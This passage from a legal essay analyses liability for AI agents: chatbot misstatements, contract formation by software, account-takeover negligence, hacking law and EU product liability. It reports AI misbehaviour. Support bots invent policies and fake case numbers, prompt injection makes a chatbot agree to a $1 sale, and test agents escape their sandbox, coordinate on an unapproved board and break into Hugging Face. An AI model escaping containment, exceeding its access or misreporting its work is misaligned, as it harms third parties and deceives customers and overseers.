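2. The statement was untrue or misleading. Air Canada's own page contradicted it.
3. Air Canada was careless. The tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.
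5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at short notice if the full fare had been the only option.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It calculated the damages as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare, so Air Canada effectively had to honour the chatbot's answer.

The decision has little weight as precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. It decided this one on written submissions, with Moffatt unrepresented and an employee acting for the airline. Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, in a message to a mailing list of legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. The tribunal also had very little to analyse, because Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked or produce the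 contract terms it relied on. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

The finding that Air Canada was careless is the part of the decision most open to challenge in later cases. Another company might argue that it took reasonable care by showing how it had tested its chatbot and how rarely the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada offered no such evidence, so the tribunal did not have to consider how much care is enough.

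### The German rulings

German courts have gone further, because some of the claims they heard did not depend on carelessness. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making false statements about two publishers in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. A search for one publisher's name and the German word for "scam" had produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps. Google's AI had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection.

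An ordinary search engine in Germany has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The court refused Google this protection because the overview was Google's own statement, not a list of other people's pages. It also found that Google could have compared the overview with its sources.

Google argued that users could follow the links and check for themselves, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that it was no defence. A publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the headline. Google's AI overview likewise made sense on its own, and it carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

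The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. The publishers were third parties defending their reputations, not customers who had relied on an answer, and the court awarded no damages and decided nothing about contracts. Because the publishers had complained, the court also left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. The ruling is an interim injunction, and Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). No appeal decision appears to have been published by early December.

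Other German courts have since ruled on similar summaries. In September the Aachen Regional Court followed Munich in a case about a doctor whom Google's AI Mode had confused with a convicted professor. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the doctor had alerted Google twice and it had declined to act. But a Berlin court held on 1 June that Google was not itself using perfume makers' trade marks when its AI summaries compared their products with cheap imitations. According to *LG Berlin II* (Beckmann, 2026), the court thought Google merely provided the technical means of presenting other people's content. The rulings may be compatible, since trade mark law has its own test for "use", but they describe the same kind of product very differently.

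#### A clinic's own chatbot

A less famous case is closer to the retailer's position. Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments, used a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. The chatbot wrongly told a visitor that the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued under unfair competition law, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm granted its claim in full.

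Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's conduct. It added that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate text. The court treated the chatbot as a technical means of talking to customers and found that Aesthetify had enough control over it. As evidence of that control, the court noted that the false answers stopped after Aesthetify responded to the complaint by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the German word for "specialist".

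Leaving an agent's error in place would be worse for a deployer than repairing it, even if the deployer worries that the repair proves it could have prevented the error. The repair was not why Aesthetify ended up in court. It was sued after it refused the association's request for €260 in costs and a formal undertaking to pay a penalty if the false claims appeared again. Google lost on a similar point. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the Munich court still saw a risk of repetition after the text had disappeared, partly because Google had given no such undertaking.

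In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the Hamm judgment as not final, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, sees the judgment as an early sign that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other website content. That reading seems right and matches the reasoning in *Moffatt*. Neither court accepted that a company can separate itself from its chatbot's answers, although only the Canadian claim required carelessness.

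### How software makes a contract

A contract depends on whether the retailer agreed to it, which is difficult to judge when no employee saw the conversation. In the United States, this is mostly resolved by the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Its term "electronic agent" covers any program that acts or responds without a person's review, including both a simple checkout page and the retailer's support agent.

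Section 14 allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a person or another electronic agent, even if nobody on either side knew of the program's actions or reviewed the terms. The retailer therefore cannot escape a sale merely because no employee approved it. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and they expected courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent". New York has no equivalent of section 14, but the federal E-SIGN Act applies there. It prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the party being bound.

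Section 10 deals with errors and mainly protects the customer. A customer who types 11 kettles instead of one can cancel if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. They must promptly report it, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The section gives no matching right to a retailer whose agent quotes the wrong price. The ordinary law of mistake, which is less generous, governs those errors.

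The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which a United Nations trade law body adopted in 2024, addresses surprising behaviour more directly. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the party that uses the system for that purpose, even if the action was unexpected. However, the other party may not rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The model law has force only in countries that enact it, but this test is useful for agents because it depends on what both sides could reasonably expect.

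EU countries apply their own contract law, and German courts start from much the same position. In a 2012 case about an airline's booking system, the Federal Court of Justice held that the company makes the declaration and the computer only communicates it.

### Is an AI agent a legal agent?

The word "agent" is misleading here, because in law an agent is a person who acts for another, such as an employee who signs contracts for a retailer. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law published in 2006, defines agency as a relationship to which both parties consent. Each party must be a person or an organisation that can hold rights and owe duties. A program cannot, so the Restatement's commentary classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, its user is in the same position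 as the user of any other faulty tool.

In the essay *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company must honour contracts that its human agents sign, and it is answerable for errors in what its writers publish. If using AI removed those responsibilities, companies would have a reason to replace people with software that is cheaper and free of legal consequences.

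The argument about incentives is strong, but in most cases existing law already gives the result recommended in the essay. If the agent is a tool, its statements are the retailer's statements. If it is a legal agent, the retailer must honour promises within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the retailer's own conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that the agent may make the promise. A private instruction to refund no more than $100 would not defeat apparent authority, because customers cannot see the instruction.

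Agency law could help deployers in some disputes. A retailer could argue that its AI agent had exceeded its authority, a defence that is awkward to apply if the agent is treated as a tool. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the customer can often sue that person instead, but an AI agent has no money and cannot be sued. It seems better to adopt the principle that deployers answer for their agents without the defences that assume a second responsible person.

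### An invented refund policy

The customer with the blender has a good case if they asked about returns before buying. The retailer was mistaken about what its agent had offered, but under US law a mistake by one side usually undoes a contract only if the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcement would be unconscionable. Sixty days is an ordinary return period, so nothing about the agent's answer suggested a mistake, and making the retailer take back a $140 blender is not unconscionable.

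The retailer's best reply is that the checkout page showed the correct 30-day limit and the customer accepted it. *Moffatt* suggests that customers do not have to reconcile two parts of a website, but it was not a contract case, and the tribunal never saw the airline's terms. A US court might give more weight to terms that the customer had to accept before paying. Some states restrict negligent misrepresentation claims over purely financial losses, so an American customer may do better with a contract or consumer protection claim.

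If the customer asked on the tenth day after buying, the answer did not influence the purchase. They could still have relied on it by keeping the blender until day 45 instead of returning it within the 30 days. A customer who asked on day 40 has a much weaker case, because the return period had already ended and the false answer did not cause them to miss it.

AI agents do sometimes invent policies. In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor found that switching devices logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a support bot called "Sam" emailed them to say this was expected under a new login policy. There was no such policy, and the company was investigating a bug. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. A false restriction like this does not create a new contract term, so it would not take away users' existing rights, but it can persuade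 them not to use those rights.

An agent can also confirm a person's error. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its AI agent in July 2026. An email had told a subscriber that the price would rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24 rolls, when the second figure should also have been for 48. The subscriber questioned the increase, and the agent confirmed it. Because the subscriber had checked, as a careful customer should, it would be hard to argue that relying on the agent's answer was unreasonable.

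Mitchell also describes a Facebook support agent that gave a user a made-up case number and later told the user that it had not created a ticket. Such false reports can do more harm than a wrong price, because a customer who thinks an employee is handling a complaint may let a deadline pass. The retailer can prevent made-up case numbers by having the ticketing system, not the model, supply them.

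### A laptop for $1

Suppose someone tells the agent to agree with everything they say, then offers $1 for a $900 laptop, and the agent replies, "That's a deal." Mitchell mentions a real case in which a man tricked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell him a Chevrolet for $1.

The retailer should win this dispute. Courts interpret an offer as a reasonable person in the customer's position would understand it, and nobody who has just manipulated a chatbot could reasonably think the shop meant to sell a laptop for $1. A court could find there was no contract, or let the retailer cancel the contract because the customer knew of the mistake. The retailer would also win under the UNCITRAL test if it could not reasonably have expected its agent to agree. After so many public examples, a retailer that lets a model set prices without limit may find that harder to claim. But the customer's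 bad faith should still count against them under the ordinary law of mistake.

A price of $600 is a harder case. If the customer got it by lying about a competitor's offer, the retailer can probably cancel the sale for misrepresentation. If the customer only kept asking for a better price, they have done nothing wrong, and a third off a laptop is a plausible discount.

Even then, a retailer may be able to cancel the contract under California law. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a dealer to advertise a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. A buyer who did not know of the error tried to pay the advertised price. The California Supreme Court found a contract but let the dealer cancel it, because the dealer had made the mistake in good faith and enforcement would have been unconscionable.

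US courts may be less willing to excuse a retailer whose AI agent agrees to the wrong price. They can make a party bear the risk of a mistake if it knew that its information was limited and went ahead anyway. The dealer did not expect the newspaper to misprint the price, whereas the retailer knows that language models make mistakes and chose to let one negotiate. The retailer can avoid this argument by having ordinary software take the price from the catalogue and reject any discount above a fixed limit. The agent could still write "That's a deal", but the customer would see the correct price before paying.

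### A bargain between two agents

A customer might instead use their own agent to buy the laptop. Suppose the retailer allows discounts of up to 15%, and the two agents agree on $765. Under section 14 of UETA, this can be a valid contract even though neither the customer nor any employee has read the negotiation. The price is within the retailer's limit, so it has no good reason to complain.

Suppose the customer's agent also accepts a two-year service plan at $15 a month, which the customer never wanted. The retailer can argue that the agent's acceptance counts as the customer's, because the customer chose to use the agent. The right to correct errors under section 10 probably does not help, because it covers errors an individual makes when dealing with an electronic agent, and here the customer's software made the error. An EU consumer would be better off, because they can usually withdraw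 from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason.

The retailer can also act in bad faith. It could use prompt injection, the method used against the seller in the $1 laptop example, by hiding text on its product page that tells visiting agents to add the service plan. The retailer would then know that the customer had not really chosen the plan, and should not be able to enforce it.

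An honest mistake is harder to resolve when two programs made the contract, because the law of mistake depends on what somebody knew. The leading case is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software. In April 2017 a fault on the exchange led B2C2's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

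The programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore asked what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when writing the software. He had set the extreme price as a precaution in case market data was missing, not to exploit someone else's mistake, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked instead what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. On that approach, B2C2 could not have kept the money, because the price was so far from the market.

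The majority's test does not work well for agents built on language models. If the customer's agent gets the laptop for $9, no programmer chose that price or could have predicted it, and the customer may have asked only for the best deal. A court looking for a programmer who knew of the mistake would find nobody, so the retailer would lose however absurd the price was.

Mance's approach seems more suitable. A customer who sees a $9 receipt for a $900 laptop knows immediately that something has gone wrong, whereas a $700 receipt gives no such warning. The customer charged $9 also loses little if the retailer cancels the order and refunds the money before delivery. The customer's instructions matter too, because someone who told their agent to trick shops into selling laptops for $9 acted in bad faith from the start. These are arguments about what courts should do, and no leading decision has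 yet tested them in a case involving two language models.

### Do disclaimers and AI notices protect the deployer?

The retailer could put a notice above the chat saying "You are talking to an AI assistant, which can make mistakes." It should tell customers that they are dealing with an AI in any case. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Concealing it also annoys customers. Cursor's users complained that nobody had told them "Sam" was a bot.

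The notice probably gives little legal protection, because it does not help a customer work out which answers are wrong. Someone who reads that the agent can make mistakes still has no reason to doubt a 60-day return period. Aesthetify argued that the public knows AI makes errors, and it lost on every claim. Utah's 2024 AI law also bars businesses from defending certain consumer protection claims by blaming generative AI for a false statement.

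A warning might count for slightly more under the Munich ruling. The court noted that Google's overview contained no hint of unreliability, so a clear warning might have changed part of the court's reasoning. But the court's point about usefulness would still apply. A retailer that invites customers to ask about returns can hardly argue that they should ignore the answers.

Small print stating that nothing the agent says is binding has other weaknesses. Air Canada tried to rely on its written terms but did not produce them, so *Moffatt* does not settle whether such a term works. Low, replying to Hedley on the same mailing list, asked whether a clause limiting the contract to its written terms would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada. In the EU, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive's list of terms that may be unfair to consumers includes terms limiting a seller's obligation to respect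 commitments made by its agents. It is unsettled whether "agents" includes software, but a court could easily apply the same reasoning to a chatbot.

Specific notices are more useful. The retailer could write beside the chat box, "The assistant cannot change prices or return periods. Your order page shows the terms that apply." A customer who reads this has less reason to rely on an unusual discount. The notice also limits the agent's apparent authority, if a court applies agency law. It protects the retailer less when the agent misstates the existing policy, and it may fail completely if the agent tells the customer that it has checked and they can rely on the 60 days.

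Showing customers the correct terms when they decide would help more. Ordinary software can insert the current returns policy whenever someone asks about returns, and the checkout page can repeat the price and return period before payment. The retailer should also keep a record of the conversation, since the customer may have a screenshot, as Moffatt did.

When a customer reports a wrong answer, an employee should correct it before the customer relies on it further. The employee should also have authority to honour a small promise that the customer has already relied on. Air Canada offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon, then fought a claim for C$880 and had to pay C$812.02. Refunding a $140 blender will usually cost less than disputing the claim.

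## Who is liable when an agent's actions cause harm?

Suppose a stranger persuades the retailer's agent to put a new email address on a customer's account, then resets the password and spends $2,000 on the stored card. The customer never spoke to the agent, so they cannot claim that it misled them or promised them anything, only that its actions harmed them. In the United States, the usual claim would be negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care.

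The attack works like the one at Meta, but Meta was responsible for both the agent and the code behind it. Here the retailer bought the agent from a vendor that built it on another company's model, so the customer could sue any of the three.

### Negligence after an account takeover

The California Legislature's *CONCURRENCE IN SENATE AMENDMENTS* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, sets out what a plaintiff in California has to prove. Against the retailer, the case would look like this:

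1. **Duty of care.** Everyone in California has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. A shop that stores customers' card details probably owes them this duty.
2. **Breach.** The retailer let its agent change an address without checking who was asking. The check is cheap, and after the attacks on Meta the retailer could hardly call the risk unknown.
3. **Causation.** The check would have stopped the takeover, and a takeover is a foreseeable result of leaving it out.
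4. **Damage.** The thief spent $2,000.

The duty is uncertain because courts often restrict negligence claims when the only loss is money. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak drove away their customers. A customer with an account has a closer relationship with the retailer than those businesses had with the gas company, so a court may make an exception. The customer might also sue for breach of contract or under consumer protection law.

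The retailer could argue that the thief is responsible, since a thief's crime can count as an independent cause that relieves a careless defendant of liability. US courts generally reject this argument when the crime is what the missing precaution should have prevented.

The customer's biggest problem may be proving damage, because the card issuer will usually refund the $2,000, leaving mainly lost time. The issuer can often recover the money from the retailer, so the retailer may pay without anybody suing. Many of Meta's victims lost the use of an account, which is harder to value.

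The customer also has to show that people at the retailer were careless. When an employee negligently injures somebody while working, the employer is liable even if it chose and supervised the employee well. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong. Software has no legal duties to breach, so the rule does not readily apply to an AI agent. This matters little if the retailer left out an obvious check, but it does matter if the retailer took every reasonable precaution and the agent still did harm.

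#### Dividing the blame

| Defendant | Strongest allegation | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | It gave the agent power over accounts without checking who was asking | The vendor had assured it that the software made this check |
| Vendor | It sold an account tool with no check, or with the check off by default | It supplied the check and the retailer turned it off |
| Model developer | It knew that people can talk models into harmful tool calls | The request looked ordinary, so a better model would also have complied |

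Causation is hardest to prove against the model developer, because better training would probably not stop a plain request like those at Meta. The developer would be more likely to be held liable if hidden text in a delivery note had taken control of the model. Even then, it could show in its defence that it had published the model's failure rates and warned deployers, though those figures would also prove that it knew about the weakness.

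Suppose the customer loses $10,000 that no bank refunds, and a jury puts 50% of the fault on the retailer, 40% on the vendor and 10% on the customer for ignoring an email about the change. A California court would reduce the award to $9,000. Because the loss is financial, the customer could collect the full $9,000 from either company, which could then seek the other's share. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the retailer pays the full amount.

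### California's AB 316

The retailer might argue instead that nobody told the agent to save the address and that it acted autonomously. California's AB 316 has barred this defence since 1 January 2026. Under the law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm. That covers the retailer, the vendor and the model developer.

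The legislature worried that a company might use the rule on independent causes to argue that its own software broke the chain of causation. No court had ruled on such a defence, so AB 316 was preventive. The legislature's analysis gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. At an unmarked road closure, the software accelerates and the car hits a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the company cannot defend itself by arguing that the software decided to accelerate.

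TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability (liability regardless of the care taken) and removed arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final text largely answers this objection, because a September 2025 amendment made clear that defendants keep every other defence, including causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The injured pedestrian still has to show that the company designed or tested the software carelessly.

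Under AB 316, the retailer may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. For an unpredictable system, these arguments are nearly the same, so courts will find them difficult to separate. A court could ask whether the retailer should have foreseen that an agent with power over accounts would sometimes change one wrongly, and it clearly should have. Or the court could ask whether the retailer should have foreseen the exact sequence of events, a test that would excuse far more defendants. The first approach seems closer to the law's purpose.

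AB 316 also does not determine how to divide a loss between companies, but its basic idea has support outside California. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper which argues that a system's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility.

### Mobley v. Workday

Vendors often argue that they only supply software and their clients make the decisions. The most important test of this argument so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

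Workday argued that it was not the employer, but in July 2024 the court let the main claims proceed because federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. "Agent" here is a legal term and refers to Workday, not its software. The court held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting candidates. It contrasted this with a spreadsheet that only sorts applicants as the employer instructs. It dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

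In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim. In both rulings, the court let the claims go forward without deciding whether the software discriminated.

The case matters to a retailer that uses an agent to screen applicants for warehouse jobs. A rejected applicant could sue both the retailer and the vendor, because making the vendor liable does not release the employer. The case does not directly help the customer whose account a thief took over, because it depends on the wording of discrimination laws, but its distinction between deciding and sorting could influence other cases. For example, a vendor whose agent decides which customers get refunds has taken over more of the retailer's work than one that supplies a chat window.

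### The hacking statute and Hugging Face

An agent can also harm an organisation that has no connection with the deployer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, allows both prosecutions and lawsuits by victims. It was written for human hackers, and an intrusion in July 2026 showed that it fits agents poorly.

#### What happened

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some of their safeguards reduced. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes the test environment as cut off from the internet except for a single link through another company's software. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that software and reached the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face's live systems and carried out about 17,000 actions there. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that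 its models had carried it out.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a later investigation by the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 agents had carried out the attack.

If an employee had taken the actions described in the published accounts of the AI agent, a prosecutor would have a strong case. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in those accounts would produce something like an indictment with a confession.

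#### The intent problem

The CFAA punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge".

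Lawyers have suggested three ways around this:

- **Past incidents.** Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this. Anthropic disclosed soon after OpenAI that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. But knowing that agents sometimes escape is not the same as knowing that one is inside a particular company's servers.
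- **Wilful blindness.** Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) notes that courts can treat people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided confirming it. This might catch a company that switched off its logs so as not to learn what its agents were doing, but poor monitoring alone would probably not be enough.
- **Recklessness.** One part of the CFAA covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Cohen and colleagues think that testing a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside could qualify.

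The recklessness argument is incomplete, because recklessness is enough only for the damage and the access must still be intentional. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program spread across university and government computers. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged only the harm it would do, whereas nobody intended the entry at Hugging Face.

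A conviction for a first, unexpected intrusion therefore seems unlikely. Hugging Face would face a similar problem if it sued under the CFAA, since a civil claim also requires a violation of the statute. It could instead sue for negligence, which does not require intent, and point to the decision to leave a link in the test environment.

#### What this means for an ordinary deployer

The retailer's agent might enter a system it shouldn't, even though the retailer is unlikely to run hacking tests. Suppose an employee tells the agent to get a missing parcel's records from the courier's website "however you can", and it guesses a staff password. Alston & Bird expects such a case to depend on whether the intrusion was a foreseeable result of the vague instruction. If the employee had told the agent to guess passwords, the agent would be the employee's tool. If it broke in while doing a narrow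 task that had never caused trouble, criminal intent would be very hard to prove.

The retailer's legal position gets worse after the first warning. If its log shows the agent guessing passwords on Monday and the retailer lets the agent continue, the retailer can no longer say that an intrusion on Tuesday was a surprise. An executive order signed in June 2026 directs the Justice Department to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI agents, but it does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

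### Amazon v. Perplexity

The agents at Hugging Face had nobody's permission. Liability is less clear when a customer permits an agent to use their account but the website does not.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop for its user. Customers gave Comet access to their Amazon accounts. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the access, but says it continued. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law, and in March 2026 a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The court thought Amazon was likely to show that the access could be unauthorised even though the customers had agreed to it.

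Earlier cases from the same region support this result. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company broke the law by entering Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had given permission. The court treated public pages differently in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), concluding that collecting data anyone could see without a password probably did not violate the CFAA.

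Alston & Bird reported on 30 July 2026 that the injunction was on hold while the Ninth Circuit considered Perplexity's appeal. Unlike at Hugging Face, intent was not an obstacle in this case. Perplexity knew that its product was entering Amazon accounts and that Amazon objected, so Amazon did not have to prove that a person had directed each visit.

The best argument for Perplexity's side is that customers should be free to choose who shops for them. Otherwise, a large store could shut out agents that compare its prices with a rival's. The store can reply that it has to deal with the fraud and mistaken orders that outside agents cause. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would strengthen the customers' position. According to his office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), it would create a framework for people to designate agents to act for them on large online platforms.

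Until the law is settled, the retailer should get the courier's permission before its agent logs in to the courier's website, and should stop if the courier objects. If the retailer wants to keep customers' agents off its own site, it should block them and tell their makers in writing that they are not allowed, because a term in its conditions of use would be weaker evidence that it had refused access.

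### The EU's Product Liability Directive

In the EU, some injured people will soon be able to claim compensation without proving carelessness. The new Product Liability Directive applies, through national laws, to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not clearly cover software. The new directive clearly covers software, including AI systems, whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

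A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, cybersecurity requirements and the effects of a product's ability to keep learning. The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that a hacker also contributed to the damage. It can avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but it would struggle to argue this for prompt injection, which has been publicly known for years.

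#### Who may claim, and for what

Only natural persons can suffer damage that the directive covers, although an insurer that has paid them can take over the claim. They need not have bought the product. The damage must be an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or the destruction or corruption of private property or data. Suppose the retailer's agent can also restart the connected freezers that the shop sells:

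| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The agent turns off a family's freezer and the food spoils | Yes, as damage to private property |
| The same fault spoils food that a restaurant keeps for its business | No, because the property is used only for business |
| The agent permanently deletes a customer's family photographs | Yes, as destruction of private data |
| An agent deletes a company's booking records, as at PocketOS | No, because the data is used professionally |
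| A thief spends $2,000 from a hijacked account | No, because it is purely a financial loss |
| The agent misstates the returns policy and a customer loses $140 | No, for the same reason |

The directive therefore does not cover most of the losses that a shop's agent is likely to cause. Victims have to rely on contract law, data protection law or national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Even a family that loses its photographs may recover only the cost of restoring them, because each country decides whether to compensate for sentimental value.

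#### Evidence

The family with the spoiled food has no access to the agent's logs. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

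A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If the family would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its link to the damage, they need only show that the defect or link was likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, so the retailer and the vendor have good reason to keep reliable records.

#### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

The vendor that developed the agent is normally the manufacturer, and the developer of a defective model inside it can be liable too. If both are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU.

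The retailer would become a manufacturer if it:

- developed the agent for its own use;
- put its own name on the vendor's agent and presented itself as the maker; or
- substantially modified the agent outside the vendor's control.

A modification is substantial if it counts as substantial under product safety rules. Where there are no such rules, it must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must also create a new hazard or increase the risk. Rewriting the agent's greeting would not qualify. Connecting a customer service agent to people's freezers probably would, if the vendor had designed the agent only to answer questions. It is unclear where changes to the agent's instructions fall between these examples, so the retailer should ask the vendor which uses its risk assessment covers.

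The retailer cannot avoid this liability with a notice in the chat, because the directive does not let companies exclude or limit it by contract with the injured person.

### Should the United States change its law?

The US has no equivalent federal statute. Many states have not settled whether software counts as a product under their laws, and victims who sue for negligence face the problems described above. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports few precedents on who pays for an agent's damage or how careful its developer must be. The main disagreement is over whether courts can settle these questions with existing law or Congress should legislate, either by imposing new duties or by making developers pay even when they were careful.

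#### Existing law is enough

The Trump administration maintains that existing law should hold companies responsible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing law would work better than new rules. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes a similar view. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson said in September that this was not the time for new laws. He also warned against taking advice on regulation only from the companies that already dominate the industry.

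Ferguson has long been wary of penalising AI companies for what their products might do. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency later cancelled the order. But he does not excuse companies whose agents have done harm. He objects to describing agents as if they were people, because this helps companies avoid blame for what their tools do. In late September the FTC reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that covers their safety controls and agents that left their test environments.

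The best argument for this position is that courts can respond to what actually happens, whereas Congress would have to guess. Ohm, who also supports new laws, told senators that the common law's strength is its flexibility. The Air Canada tribunal decided its case without a chatbot statute, and the *Amazon* court applied a hacking law from the 1980s to a shopping agent. Existing law can also impose liability on whichever company was careless. In the account takeover, that would be the retailer or the vendor, either of which could have prevented it cheaply.

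Existing law is weaker on proof and deterrence. A customer who lost $140 will rarely sue, and one who does may need the model developer's internal tests to show what went wrong. The FTC can investigate without a plaintiff and does not need to prove intent. However, customers cannot sue under the FTC Act, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision the agency has found it harder to win refunds for them. Existing law also leaves a gap when nobody was careless. Stanciuc reported that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

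#### New duties based on fault

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports only plans to introduce it. The fullest account of its terms is in Chinese, by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the CFAA in two main ways:

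- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
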